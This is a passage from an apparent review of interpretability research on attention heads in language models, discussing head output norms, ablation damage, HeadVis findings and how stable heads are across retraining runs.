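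The attention patterns also suggest that the selected heads have large norms. The random heads gave much of their attention to the first token, as dormant heads do, whereas the selected heads attended more to the last few tokens. Many of the random heads may therefore have had very small outputs on these prompts. If so, some of the difference in damage arises because the selected heads had larger outputs, and a control group matched by norm would be more informative.

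In another experiment, the researchers passed the trained vector through the value and output matrices of all the later heads, summed the results, and inserted the sum in place of the original vector. This recovered much of the accuracy gain. The calculation leaves out the attention weights, and the researchers rescaled the sum to the length of the original vector. The experiment therefore supports the claim that these matrices turn the vector in a useful direction, but it doesn't measure the size of any head's actual output.

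### Stated facts against remembered facts

If a prompt states that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome and then asks where the tower is, a model can copy "Rome" from the prompt or recall "Paris" from training. *Causality for Natural Language Processing* (Jin, 2024) describes this as a competition of mechanisms, and includes Jin's work with Ortu and other colleagues on where in the model one mechanism wins.

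They inspected what parts of the model contribute to the logits and modified attention weights. They found traces of the competition in several kinds of component, and positions where changing the attention strongly influenced which mechanism prevailed.

Neither inspecting the logits nor modifying attention is a good test of small heads. Inspecting the logits tends to single out heads with a large direct effect, and modifying attention can change the size of a head's output. If a head gives the word "Rome" a weight of 0.1 and a researcher multiplies that weight by 5, the word's part of the head's output becomes five times as large. A change in the answer would then show that the head can decide the outcome when its output is larger than usual, but not that its normal output was decisive. Setting the weight to zero would be closer to an ablation.

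Researchers have also linked some attention heads to whether a model refuses harmful requests.

### Broad data and narrow tasks

Most of the heads above were named for what they do on a single task. In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) studied what heads in Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5 do across ordinary data. They found that a name taken from one task can describe only a small part of a head's behaviour.

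One early head helps the model track line width by attending from one line break to the previous one. On broader data, it also connects the pieces of long words and years that the tokenizer has split, such as the "1" and "776" of 1776. The researchers tested a range of years and found that the head attends strongly only for 1000 to 1986, which they hadn't noticed from individual examples.

A head like this could have three quite different typical norms. If it writes long vectors for years and short ones at line breaks, its average norm over ordinary text would hide the short writes, which the model might need for line width. Averaging had the opposite effect on the rarely active head in the previous section, making its large output look small.

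A second head was known for selecting the right option in multiple-choice questions, but none of the examples that activated it most were of that kind. It also responded to dialogue and to text labelled by sentiment. Luger and colleagues think it more generally finds content that the model has marked as relevant and is about to repeat. They aren't fully convinced, because they studied only a few examples in detail and don't have a description precise enough to test on the others.

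A third example resembles the way previous-token and induction heads work together. In a passage about a trip to Zambia, one head attended strongly from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to an unrelated word, "a". An earlier head had attended from that "a" to the name of a Zambian charity and written information about Zambia at the position of "a". The later head appears to attend more strongly when the two places don't match. When the researchers replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", its attention to "a" fell from 0.87 to 0.08, while the median for the other 51 African countries they tried was 0.27.

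So a head in a commercial model can store information at an uninformative word, and that information can determine where a later head attends. But the experiment changed the country in the text, not the earlier head's output. Luger and colleagues performed no ablations and don't report the norm of that output.

HeadVis also tends to show a head's largest outputs. To check whether a head has several distinct behaviours, it looks for clusters among the token pairs for which the head writes the longest vectors. It would therefore miss any behaviour in which the head consistently writes short vectors.

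Luger and colleagues suggest that some functions might be hidden because they are spread over the weak outputs of many heads, each of which seems to have a different function when its output is strong. Small outputs would then be important collectively, even if no single one was critical. Luger and colleagues suspect that heads share functions, but they have no confirmed example in a real language model.

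### Does a retrained model have the same critical heads?

The circuit in GPT-2 small comes from one trained model. In *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) asked whether training the same design again from a different random start produces the same heads. They trained 26 types of small model, running each two-, four- and eight-layer type 50 times and each of the two GPT-2 small types five times.

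For each head in one run, they looked for the most similar head in the same layer of every other run. They defined the head's stability as

S_h = average over other runs of max_j s(h, j)

where s(h, j) is the average cosine similarity between the attention patterns of heads h and j on 100 prompts. In an eight-layer model, average stability was 1.0 in the first layer but only about 0.70 in the fifth. Heads in the middle layers were generally the least stable, and the dip was larger in deeper models.

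A stable head in this sense has a counterpart with a similar attention pattern, but the two heads could still write different vectors. The residual stream was more stable than the heads, which could mean that different runs reach similar results by dividing the computation differently between heads. But the researchers used a different similarity measure for the residual stream, so the two sets of scores aren't on the same scale.

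Bali and colleagues also zeroed each head in one run of each type and recorded the increase in perplexity, a measure of prediction error. They report that the deeper the layer, the more important its unstable heads are relative to the rest of the layer. If this holds, some of the most important heads in late layers are the hardest to find again in a new run.

The evidence for it is weak, and they partly acknowledge this by calling the correlations small and noisy. Each correlation covers only the heads in one layer. If there were no real relationship, a correlation across eight heads would typically differ from zero by about 0.38 by chance, and one across 16 heads by about 0.26. Zero ablation adds uncertainty because it also removes any constant output that later layers rely on.

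They also found that models trained with AdamW, an optimiser with a form of weight decay, had smaller head outputs on average than models trained with plain Adam, yet predicted text about equally well. A small absolute norm therefore needn't have any consequences, since the rest of the model can adapt to it during training. This is another reason to compare each head's norm with those of the other heads in its layer.

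### The missing plot

Plotting each head's norm against the damage from ablating it would answer much of this question, because any critical small-norm heads would appear in the corner with low norm and high damage. No such plot seems to exist for a language model, although several studies have made similar measurements. Li and colleagues compared head norm with the damage from freezing a head's attention pattern, which leaves the head in place. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues zeroed heads with small pre-projection norms, but in groups rather than one at a time.

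None of these studies reports a named critical head with a measured norm well above its layer's mean, either. It is reasonable to guess that previous-token heads and the heads that use task vectors have such norms, given their attention patterns.

Bali and colleagues measured both the average size of head outputs and the damage from removing each head, but they didn't compare the two head by head. They have published their code and the weights of all their models, so anyone could plot damage against output size for each head in GPT-2 small. Repeating the plot over five training runs would also show whether a small critical head in one run has a small critical counterpart in the others.
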